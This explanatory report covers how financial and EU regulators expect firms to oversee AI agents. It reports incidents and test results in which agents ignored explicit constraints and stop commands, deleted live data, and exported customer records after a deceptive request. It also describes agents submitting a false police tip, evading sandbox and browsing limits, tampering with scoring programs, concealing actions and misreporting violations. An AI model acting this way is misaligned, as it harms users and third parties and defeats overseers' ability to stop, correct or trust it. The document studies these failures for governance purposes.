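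Reducing the number of requests or alerts addresses a cause of fatigue. The medical centre with 48 alerts per admission replaced its system with a more selective one, which produced 75 per cent fewer alerts and which doctors accepted better. Other proposals include ranking alerts by severity, requiring a written reason for overriding serious ones, and using software to suppress alerts that a doctor always dismisses. Such software could hide an important alert from doctors who have stopped reading them. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, single-site studies have shown each of these proposals to be feasible, which is weaker evidence than a trial across several hospitals would provide.

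The evidence for AI-assisted review is stronger. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

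Anthropic's automated check did far better than people at catching the dangerous commands:

| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The check alone caught 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Adding the testers would have raised the total only to 943. But these commands were meant to be obvious, and an attacker would look for ones that the check misses. When the safety firm Apollo Research tried this with synthetic attacks, the check missed 12 per cent at first and 7 per cent after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

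Adding explanations to the model's answers is a less reliable remedy. In one radiology experiment, physicians were 7.2 percentage points more accurate with step-by-step explanations than with the model's standard output, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*. But in another study, summarised in *AI Consilium*, visual explanations did not prevent biased recommendations from misleading clinicians. A good explanation makes correct advice easier to accept, but wrong answers can also come with persuasive explanations.

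The case for training alone is weaker. The doctors in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training, which was clearly not enough to stop them from following planted errors. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

### Regulators' doubts

Financial regulators have begun to question how far firms can rely on a human in the loop. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported that executives from the Bank of England and the FSB suggested in May 2026 that it matters more for firms to retain overall accountability. The FSB's draft the following month gave a practical reason: an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them, so people cannot realistically follow each one, and another AI agent may need to help with the monitoring. The Asian Banker notes that some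 members of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, are already experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems.

Accountability does not itself catch a wrong payment, but it gives the senior manager who answers for the agent a reason to find out how many mistakes the reviewers miss, and to rely more on spending caps and payment queues, which work even when nobody is watching. For agents that execute financial transactions, especially with customers' money, the FSB's draft still suggests approval by one or two people above a set value.

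## What has happened when deployed agents went beyond their limits?

Agents have deleted live databases, exported customer records and submitted forms to real authorities when they should not have. Most evidence comes from news reports and developers' own investigations. Neither can show how common such failures are, so researchers have also started counting how often agents break the rules in tests.

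### The collected record

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, drew their cases from two public repositories of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. They read the reports behind each candidate and excluded incidents that involved no real agent, no actual harm, or no failure between an agent and the people around it. That left 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026.

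The researchers derived 12 kinds of failure from the cases and gave each incident every label its sources supported. They also recorded how much autonomy the agent had, from low, where the user takes part in each step, to high, where the agent makes and carries out decisions itself and the user only delegates, approves or observes. Two of the researchers independently labelled 139 incidents and mostly agreed.

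Seven of the 12 kinds concern limits and overrides:

| Kind of failure | What it means | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | The agent does more than the user understood they had delegated | 261 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people | 152 | 38 |
| Insufficient control | The user cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 36 |
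| No timely intervention | People can see the failure but have no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permissions given for one purpose gradually extend to others | 44 | 28 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop or overrule the agent does not restore control | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair | The people affected cannot undo or correct the outcome | 42 | 20 |

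Insufficient control includes cases where an agent ignores a constraint. For example, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database after the founder had told it to change nothing. Boundary violations include actions the user didn't request. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Wang and colleagues don't give separate counts for ignored constraints and unrequested actions.

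Two rows, insufficient control and intervention failure, cover failed attempts to redirect or stop an agent. In one case, an alignment director at Meta watched an agent built on the OpenClaw software delete emails from her inbox. She sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

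The totals include many systems that are closer to chatbots than to the invoice agent. One of the 261 boundary violations involved a photo editor that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional portrait. The high-autonomy column is therefore the better guide for a bank.

### Why the counts are not rates

No repository records how many tasks agents carry out, so it is impossible to calculate how often they exceed their limits. The 91 boundary violations at high autonomy could have come from a million tasks or a billion.

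The sample of cases is also uneven. According to Wang and colleagues, public records may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, and rarely include failures that an organisation caught internally. A bank that finds a duplicate payment and recovers the money has little reason to publicise it. The search also missed some public cases. When the researchers checked a random sample of 280 records they had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the collection is missing about 230 incidents.

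The number of incidents in a collection depends heavily on what its compilers accept. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, maintained by the evaluation group METR, has 44 cases because it accepts only those in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and took steps to conceal something or avoid detection. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified complaints from public posts, sorted by a language model. It rates 40.7 per cent as harmless and 3.4 per cent as severe. People choose which failures to post about, so these shares may be far from the shares among all failures.

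Autonomy levels are also hard to compare because most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent. A difference that seems to come from autonomy may partly come from newer products or what journalists now find interesting. Individual cases are more useful than the totals for learning how a limit failed.

### Two cases in regulated sectors

Few of the well-documented cases come from regulated firms. In the clearest one, an unnamed financial services firm used an agent to reconcile records, which means checking that two sets match. Someone sent the agent a deceptive request, and it exported the records of 45,000 customers. The software logged the export only after the data had left, so the log could help an investigation but not stop the export.

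A person could have stopped the export if the firm had required approval for it. A cap on the number of records per request would also have worked. Wang and colleagues' account rests on a single repository entry and omits how long detection took and what the firm changed, so it is weaker evidence than the cases below.

Telecommunications is also a regulated sector. In a case the AI Incident Database dates to 2018, an Australian operator's incident-management bot kept sending technicians to sites by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the bot would not have recalled the technicians who had already left.

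### Permissions that reached too far

In a case not directly connected to a regulated sector, a company called PocketOS used a Cursor coding agent for a routine job on a test system. The agent had an access key that Railway, the company's hosting provider, had issued for managing web domains, but the key also allowed it to delete live data. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the live database and all the backups stored with it.

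Even someone watching closely could not have stepped in during those nine seconds. The people who issued the key and those who gave it to the agent could have prevented the loss. Either a key that covered only web domains or a copy of the data that the agent could not reach would have been enough. The provider could also delay deletions by a few days, much as the invoice agent's payments wait until five o'clock.

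The agent afterwards wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. If that is accurate, the company had written rules for the agent but had nothing outside the agent to enforce them. Wang and colleagues do not report what PocketOS or Railway changed.

In December 2025, an engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, assigned a bug to the company's coding agent, Kiro. AWS normally requires two people to approve changes to live systems, but Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access and did not need the second approval. It deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on, which took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

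A second engineer could have refused the change if the rule had applied to the agent. The missing limit was a separate identity and set of permissions for Kiro. AWS tightened its review requirements afterwards, although this was at least the second such disruption within months. Cloud companies supply banks and hospitals, so an outage like this could interrupt a regulated firm's work even if the firm used no agents.

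### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was using its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police collect information about open cases. The model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

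Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after its AI model submitted the false tip (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). Most of the delay was in detection. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*), which leaves at most 19 days between the discovery and the call to the police. The police complained that nobody had informed them for months (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*).

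The police had no reason to look for the tip before then. When they did, they found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The receiving system had limited the harm by keeping the tip from detectives, but Anthropic could not have counted on that.

Only Anthropic could have prevented the submission. A firm would rate the possible actions of an agent with a defined job beforehand, but nobody could have done this for each page here because the pages were random. But a general rule against submitting forms on live websites would have covered every page. Anthropic could also have given the model copies of the pages to practise on.

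The tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the call. In others, Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, reached data it had no permission to read, or evaded the limits of its own browsing tool. Most were cases of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which the model cannot complete a task as given and works around the obstacle instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

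Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but it is assessing its own model and only the cases it has found so far. The company notified the agencies and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Removing the access is the more dependable of the two changes.

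None of this happened in a regulated firm. But an insurer's agent that fills in forms could send a false report to an authority in the same way, and the insurer would be accountable for it.

### Finding incidents after the event

Detection took even longer in one of four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Everyone believed the network was isolated, and the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

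Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found these incidents. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models had done, and identified three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts in that search, and in August it found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, from which software picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found no further cases as serious as the first four.

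The transcripts had existed all along, so complete logs alone did not lead to quick detection. Anthropic has since added a program that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a security exercise and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs (21 per cent), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate comes from a test of hacking skills without the usual safeguards, so it does not apply to office work. AISI no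 longer enables internet access by default.

### How often agents cheat in tests

Tests can provide the total number of runs, which incident reports lack. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on ordinary tasks that an agent could complete by cheating. Each model worked through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and the testers repeated every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

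Cheating included tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Some of the results below come from a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

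| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

How often an agent cheats depends on the model it uses. If an agent did 200 tasks a day with the same opportunities to cheat, there would be one or two cases a day with the lowest-rate model and about 126 with the highest-rate model. Real tasks may offer more or fewer opportunities.

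An average can also hide which scenarios the cheating happens in. Gemini 4 Neon would score 8 per cent if it cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23. At a bank whose work resembled those two, the agent would then cheat far more often than the average suggests.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a concern that cheating on minor tasks may be a sign of worse behaviour when more is at stake. Some evidence supports this. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

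In July, AISI tested five older models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found a narrower range of cheating rates. It counted a run as cheating if the model left the scope of a security exercise or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, according to *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026). AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the language model that counted the cases may have missed some. AISI's tasks differed from Gray Swan's, so comparing the two sets of figures does not establish whether newer models cheat less.

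AISI also asked the models whether they had broken the rules. Neither their answers nor their written reasoning revealed every violation.

Both sets of tests compare models. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the model and task the same, changing the arrangements around them, and asking whether a person could have seen, stopped and undone each failure. A bank could run the invoice agent with and without its payment queue, plant the same faulty invoices each time, and count how many wrong payments staff cancel.

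## What do financial regulators expect of firms that use agents?

Most financial regulators have no separate rules for AI agents. They apply firms' existing duties and publish guidance on how to meet them. The UK's FCA has consistently said that it does not intend to introduce AI-specific rules, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

Four groups of existing duties matter most:

- **Governance.** A firm needs adequate controls and named people in charge. A bank where nobody answers for the invoice agent has a problem before the agent makes any mistake.
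- **Customers.** An insurer whose agent wrongly rejects a claim owes the customer the same redress as if a clerk had rejected it.
- **Resilience.** Important services have to survive disruption, including the sudden loss of an agent.
- **Suppliers.** A bank stays responsible to its regulator for an agent that another company built, even if it can sue that company.

General duties also cover agents that nobody foresaw, whereas a law that defined agents precisely could soon be out of date. But general duties leave each firm to work out what "adequate controls" means for software that takes 20 actions a minute.

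The FCA launched the Mills Review, an inquiry into the future of AI in retail finance, on 27 January 2026, as the law firm CMS reports in *FCA Mills Review early indications for AI development in financial services* (2026). According to Freshfields (2026), another law firm, the review favoured keeping the existing framework without AI-specific regulation, but expected growing pressure on several sets of rules as AI systems begin to act on their own. Burges Salmon quotes a speech that gave a stronger warning, that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

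### The FSB's 12 practices

The FSB published its draft guidance on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. Both contain 12 practices, four for the firm as a whole and eight for individual uses of AI. The table below follows DIGIT's list of the final practices, with examples for the invoice agent.

| Practice | What the firm does | On the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction | The board decides how AI fits the firm's aims and appetite for risk | The board lets agents pay suppliers but not customers |
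| 2. Governance | Gives people clear responsibilities | The finance director answers for the agent |
| 3. AI risk management | Adds AI to existing risk processes and records its uses | The bank lists the agent and its limits in a register |
| 4. Adaptability | Updates skills and controls as AI changes | Clerks learn about commands hidden in invoices |
| 5. Risk assessment | Rates each use before and after launch | The bank rates the agent again before it pays foreign suppliers |
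| 6. Technology selection | Chooses technology that suits the task | An ordinary program pays the fixed monthly rent |
| 7. Data governance | Keeps data accurate, complete and secure | Staff remove duplicates from the supplier register |
| 8. Explainability | Finds out how outputs arise, or adds controls where it cannot | Each payment record shows the matching order |
| 9. Performance | Tests and monitors the system | The bank counts wrong payments as well as late ones |
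| 10. Human oversight | Matches supervision to risk and autonomy | A manager approves payments above £5,000 |
| 11. Cyber security | Prepares for attacks on and through AI | Testers send the agent fraudulent invoices |
| 12. Third-party risk | Manages its dependence on suppliers | Clerks can pay invoices if the supplier withdraws the model |

A firm that follows the practices may decide not to use AI for a task. In one of the draft's case studies, a large bank built a machine learning model for its trading business. In tests, the model did not consistently outperform the simpler program already in use, and its training data did not represent the data it would later receive. The bank postponed the model and kept the old program.

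An agent's performance is harder to judge than a predictive model's. The FSB points out that a firm has to consider whether the agent's actions were appropriate, as well as whether it reached its goal. For example, an invoice agent that paid every bill on time would pass a test of results alone, even if it had also opened the salary files.

None of the 12 practices is binding. The FSB describes them as a menu firms can choose from, and expects more of large firms and critical functions than of small firms and minor uses. A firm that follows them must still comply with local law. However, Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). An examiner might well ask a large bank why it has no register of its agents, even where no law requires one.

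### Human oversight of agents

The tenth practice contains most of the FSB's advice on agents. In the June draft, it suggests that firms prohibit some actions and require approval for high-risk ones and for any step outside the agent's original scope. Steps outside that scope can look harmless. For example, the invoice agent would need approval to research suppliers' directors online because nobody asked it to, even though the research moves no money.

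The draft also advises firms to restrict an agent's contact with outside systems, data and other agents until they are confident it can interact safely. This goes further than least privilege, which the draft recommends for agents and any sub-agents they use. Some security engineers use "least agency" for the wider idea that an agent should have no more freedom to act than its task requires. For example, an agent with read-only access to invoices has few privileges, but it has more agency if it decides when to run and what to look for.

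The draft suggests having one or two people approve large transactions. It also suggests giving agents no direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the transaction, and keeping an audit trail of everything the agent does with money.

If applied strictly, the ban on direct access would rule out the invoice agent. A bank can choose among the practices, so it can use a threshold instead, but it should be able to explain why the threshold is safe enough.

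Approval by two people ("dual authorisation") helps less than it might seem to. If each of two managers independently catches 60 per cent of wrong payments, together they catch

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84 per cent

If each manager caught 13.6 per cent, as the testers did in Anthropic's study of coding approvals, two would together catch only about 25 per cent. Both figures assume that the second manager checks as carefully as they would alone. In practice, they may be less careful when they see a signature already on the form.

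Firms should also give each agent its own identifier and monitor which tools and records it uses. The FSB regards unusually broad access as a possible sign of misuse or of an agent drifting beyond its task. Suppose the invoice agent normally opens 40 supplier records a day and one day opens 4,000. If every payment that day is correct, only the access records would reveal the change.

The draft asks firms to check for reviewers who approve everything, and also to investigate frequent rejections. If managers reject 40 per cent of the agent's requests, they may be attentive, but the agent is probably pursuing something other than what the bank wants. The FSB suggests using the record of overrides to improve both the agent and the review process.

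Finally, a firm can decide in advance when to change how it oversees an agent. The bank might let the agent pay small bills alone, but require a clerk to approve every payment if the agent makes two errors in one week.

The FSB bases these suggestions on existing guidance and on what firms and authorities report doing. The suggestions are sensible, but the case studies only illustrate the practices and don't measure how many errors each one prevents.

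### What changed in the final guidance

In the final version of its advice, the FSB calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The FSB strengthened its advice on agents because of comments on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks agents pose. DIGIT reports that the FSB also added material on documentation, transparency and suppliers.

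The clearest addition is the call for risk-based approval triggers. The draft already mentioned approval for high-risk actions, but it used "triggers" for changes from one form of oversight to another. For the invoice agent, an approval trigger might be a change to the supplier's account number in the last 30 days, which the checking program can test.

Such triggers need not conflict with the doubts about the human in the loop that Alexander reported in May, because they can send people fewer requests, limited to the riskier ones.

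The FSB also removed its suggestion that firms adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". In its final guidance, it instead says that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The comparison with employees is partly useful, because an agent also needs an identity, a supervisor, limited access and a procedure for removing that access when its work ends. But it can lead managers to expect common sense from agents. An agent told to clear the list of unpaid invoices might delete them, which a clerk would know not to do.

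### When an agent needs authorisation in the UK

Carrying on a regulated financial activity in the UK without authorisation or an exemption is a criminal offence. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (24 November 2026) is for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that plan to offer agents. The FCA is already talking to companies that want to sell personal agents to UK consumers.

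Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, places the line at the point where an agent stops giving information and starts acting, for example by moving money or arranging a loan. That is a useful first test, but an agent can need authorisation without moving any money. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, lists the activities the FCA has in mind, and they include financial advice and some information services:

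| What the agent does for a customer | Activity that may need authorisation |
|---|---|
| Pays an electricity bill from the customer's bank account | Payment services |
| Gathers balances from three banks in one place | Account information services |
| Finds a lender and passes on the customer's details | Credit broking |
| Recommends a particular investment to the customer | Financial advice |
| Invites the customer to buy shares | Financial promotion |

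A product can also start to need authorisation after launch. A budgeting agent that only explains how to save money may not need it, but the company has to reassess this if it later adds a "pay now" button. The FCA says it will keep assessing agentic products as they change and will use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary.

A company's legal position depends on what it does, not on whether it is called a technology provider. According to Buckingham Capital Consulting, a company can stay outside direct payment regulation if it supplies technology to a regulated institution and does not itself provide the payment service. If it holds customers' funds or initiates payments from their accounts, it may already need authorisation under the Payment Services Regulations 2017.

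Language models make the boundary between general information and advice harder to apply because they use personal context. In one conversation, an agent might write "Some savings accounts are tax-free", which is general information, and "With your salary and mortgage, you should move £10,000 into this fund", which looks much more like advice. The FCA expects AI providers to explain the limits of such information clearly and to back their disclaimers with operational safeguards.

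Parliament sets this boundary, so the FCA can explain it but cannot change it on its own. After the Mills Review, the FCA committed to reviewing the boundary within three to six months, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

### What stays with the firm

An authorised firm remains responsible for compliance whether it builds an agent or buys one. The FCA expects it to understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks that creates and which controls are needed in real time and under stress. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) adds examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and its work with firms testing AI.

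The Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules, requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, give them the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. Firms can now foresee that an agent may misread an instruction, so a bank that let one close customers' accounts without confirmation would find it hard to argue that a mistaken closure was unforeseeable.

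Firms must also prepare for customers who use their own agents. Albu reports that a firm should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. It should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls.

Suppose a customer lets a shopping agent spend up to £200 on a flight, and it buys one for £350. UK payment rules generally require a bank to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. The customer authorised the agent but not this price, and the bank may never have been told about the £200 limit. A bank that accepts payments from agents needs to decide beforehand how it will learn of such limits and who pays when an agent exceeds them.

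### Senior managers' accountability

Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. The FCA can act against a manager personally, for instance with a fine or a ban, if it can show that

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement,
2. the manager was responsible for the area where this happened, and
3. the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have been expected to take to prevent it.

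The regime applies to agents as written. In December 2025, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said the regulator would use it and the Consumer Duty to hold bosses responsible, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA repeated in November 2026 that responsibility stays with the business and its senior managers.

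A manager is not automatically liable for every mistake an agent makes. Suppose agents at two banks each wrongly charge 2,000 customers a late fee. At the first bank, the manager had set limits, read the monthly error reports and restricted the agent when errors rose. At the second, the manager had approved the agent's launch and never asked about it again. The FCA would have a much stronger case against the second manager, even though the customers' losses are the same.

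It is harder to judge a manager who relied on the supplier's own tests, which reported 99.9 per cent accuracy. That might be reasonable for an agent that sorts emails but not for one that refuses loans. *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), a blog post by the technology vendor Aveni, describes this uncertainty. David Geale of the FCA had said individuals were "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI, but as of June the regulator had not explained what they had to do. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance senior managers need. A&O Shearman expects clarification of how the regime applies to autonomous AI, but no change to the regime itself.

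Personal accountability gives managers a reason to ask for better controls. It can also make them too cautious, since they risk a fine if an agent fails but rarely if the bank never adopts one.

### The United States and Singapore

In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly.

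If a US bank's agent blocks a card because a conventional model gave the transaction a high fraud score, the model guidance covers the score but not the agent. The bank must still operate safely, obey consumer law and manage its suppliers. It can borrow methods from the model guidance, such as independent validation, but these work best when the output is a number that someone can later compare with what happened. They are less well suited to an agent, which produces a series of actions, because more than one course of action might have been acceptable.

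In November 2025, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed guidelines on AI risk management that cover all financial institutions and explicitly mention AI agents. They are separate from IMDA's framework for agents in all sectors.

Under the MAS proposal, a firm would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it, which includes how much autonomy the system has. The invoice agent would therefore rate higher than a program that reads the same invoices and only suggests payments, even if both used the same model. Uses with higher ratings would need stricter controls, such as testing, human oversight and monitoring.

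### How the requirements compare

| | Binding? | Are agents named? | Limits on the agent | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB practices | No | Yes | Suggests prohibited actions and triggers for approval | Suggests several forms, including a kill switch |
| FCA expectations for agents | Guidance on binding rules | Yes | Expects clear limits | Expects controls that work in real time and under stress |
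| UK senior managers regime and Consumer Duty | Yes | No | None specified | None specified |
| US model risk guidance | No | Only to exclude them | None for agents | None for agents |
| MAS proposal | No, but MAS can consider compliance when it assesses a firm | Yes | In proportion to risk | Human oversight in proportion to risk |

Only non-binding documents mention agents by name. A firm can still break binding UK rules by failing to control an agent, but those rules do not specify whether the agent needs a stop button. Trading is an exception, because EU law explicitly requires a kill function for trading algorithms.

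### The invoice agent under UK rules

The bank needs no new authorisation to use the invoice agent as long as the agent pays only the bank's own suppliers. The bank is already authorised, and paying its suppliers is not a service to customers. The company that built the agent probably needs no authorisation either if it only supplies the software. It would need authorisation if it sold the agent to small businesses and initiated payments from their accounts.

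The bank then has to decide which senior manager is accountable for the agent. The finance director is responsible for the spending, but another executive may be responsible for the technology. If their written responsibilities don't cover checking the error reports, each might assume that the other is doing it. The bank should settle this before launch and record who can change the £5,000 threshold.

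No UK rule sets that threshold. The bank needs evidence that the threshold is reasonable, such as test results, the size of past invoices and the share of planted errors that managers catch. If managers catch only 14 per cent of those errors, the bank cannot rely on their approval to make a £50,000 payment safe, so it might also require a call to the supplier.

The Consumer Duty matters little for these payments because the cleaning company is a supplier, not a retail customer. It would matter much more if the bank offered the agent to customers. The bank would then have to explain what the agent can do, let customers set limits and help them if the agent paid the wrong person.

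Resilience would also become more important. UK banks must identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption the service can suffer before the disruption causes intolerable harm. Handling the bank's own invoices is unlikely to count as an important business service, but handling customers' payments could.

Suppose the agent handles 6,000 customer payments a day, and the bank has decided that none may be more than a day late. If staff halt the agent, 20 trained clerks who each process 15 payments an hour can handle

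20 × 15 × 8 = 2,400 payments

in an eight-hour day. The other 3,600 would wait, and the backlog would grow by the same number each day. The bank would need 50 such clerks, or a simpler program that could take over, before it could halt the agent and still stay within its tolerance.

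## What do AI law and the rules for medicine, transport and infrastructure require?

The law can limit what an agent is used for, where it operates or what it does. The EU's AI Act and the rules for medical devices start from the agent's purpose. Vehicle rules also limit where it may operate, and the main guidance for infrastructure concentrates on what an agent may access and do.

### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

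The AI Act applies in every sector, but its most demanding rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains the two ways a system can be classified as high-risk. The first is through product law, if the system is a product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess it before sale. The second is through its intended purpose, if that purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III.

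The law firm Arthur Cox lists the eight areas in Annex III as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only certain uses within each area are high-risk. The table below applies the draft guidelines to agents a bank might use, following DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026).

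| What the agent does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pays suppliers' invoices | No | The use is not on the list |
| Judges whether a person can repay a mortgage | Yes | It evaluates creditworthiness for an essential service |
| Judges applications for a premium credit card | Probably not | The draft treats such cards as non-essential |
| Looks for card fraud | No, if that is its main purpose | The Act has a narrow exception for fraud detection |
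| Ranks job applicants | Yes | It materially influences who gets the job |
| Removes duplicate CVs | Usually not | It performs a procedural task |

A bank's mortgage agent does not lose its high-risk status because a person approves each decision. According to Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines make human oversight a duty that comes with that status. The bank also cannot avoid the status by splitting the work among several agents. If one agent collects applicants' data, a second scores them and a third drafts the refusals, the guidelines treat all three as a single system.

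Four exemptions cover systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without influencing new ones, or prepare an assessment that a person then makes. None covers a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

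### What a human overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14 of the Act, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that the system must enable an overseer to do:

| The overseer must be able to | On the mortgage agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A loan officer knows that the agent often misreads self-employed income, and notices when refusals double |
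| Remain aware of automation bias | The officer learns about this bias before reviewing any applications |
| Interpret the output correctly | The officer knows what a score of 620 means |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The officer grants a loan that the agent refused |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The officer stops the agent without leaving an application half processed |

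The requirement in the second row is minimal. The doctors in Pakistan followed planted errors despite their training, so awareness alone does not make people good reviewers. However, the article as a whole requires oversight to be effective and proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and its context.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Its closest requirement covers identifying people remotely from biometric data, such as faces in camera footage. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

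### Who has to do what

The Act divides most duties between two parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own mortgage agent is both. The 2026 amendments kept these definitions, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

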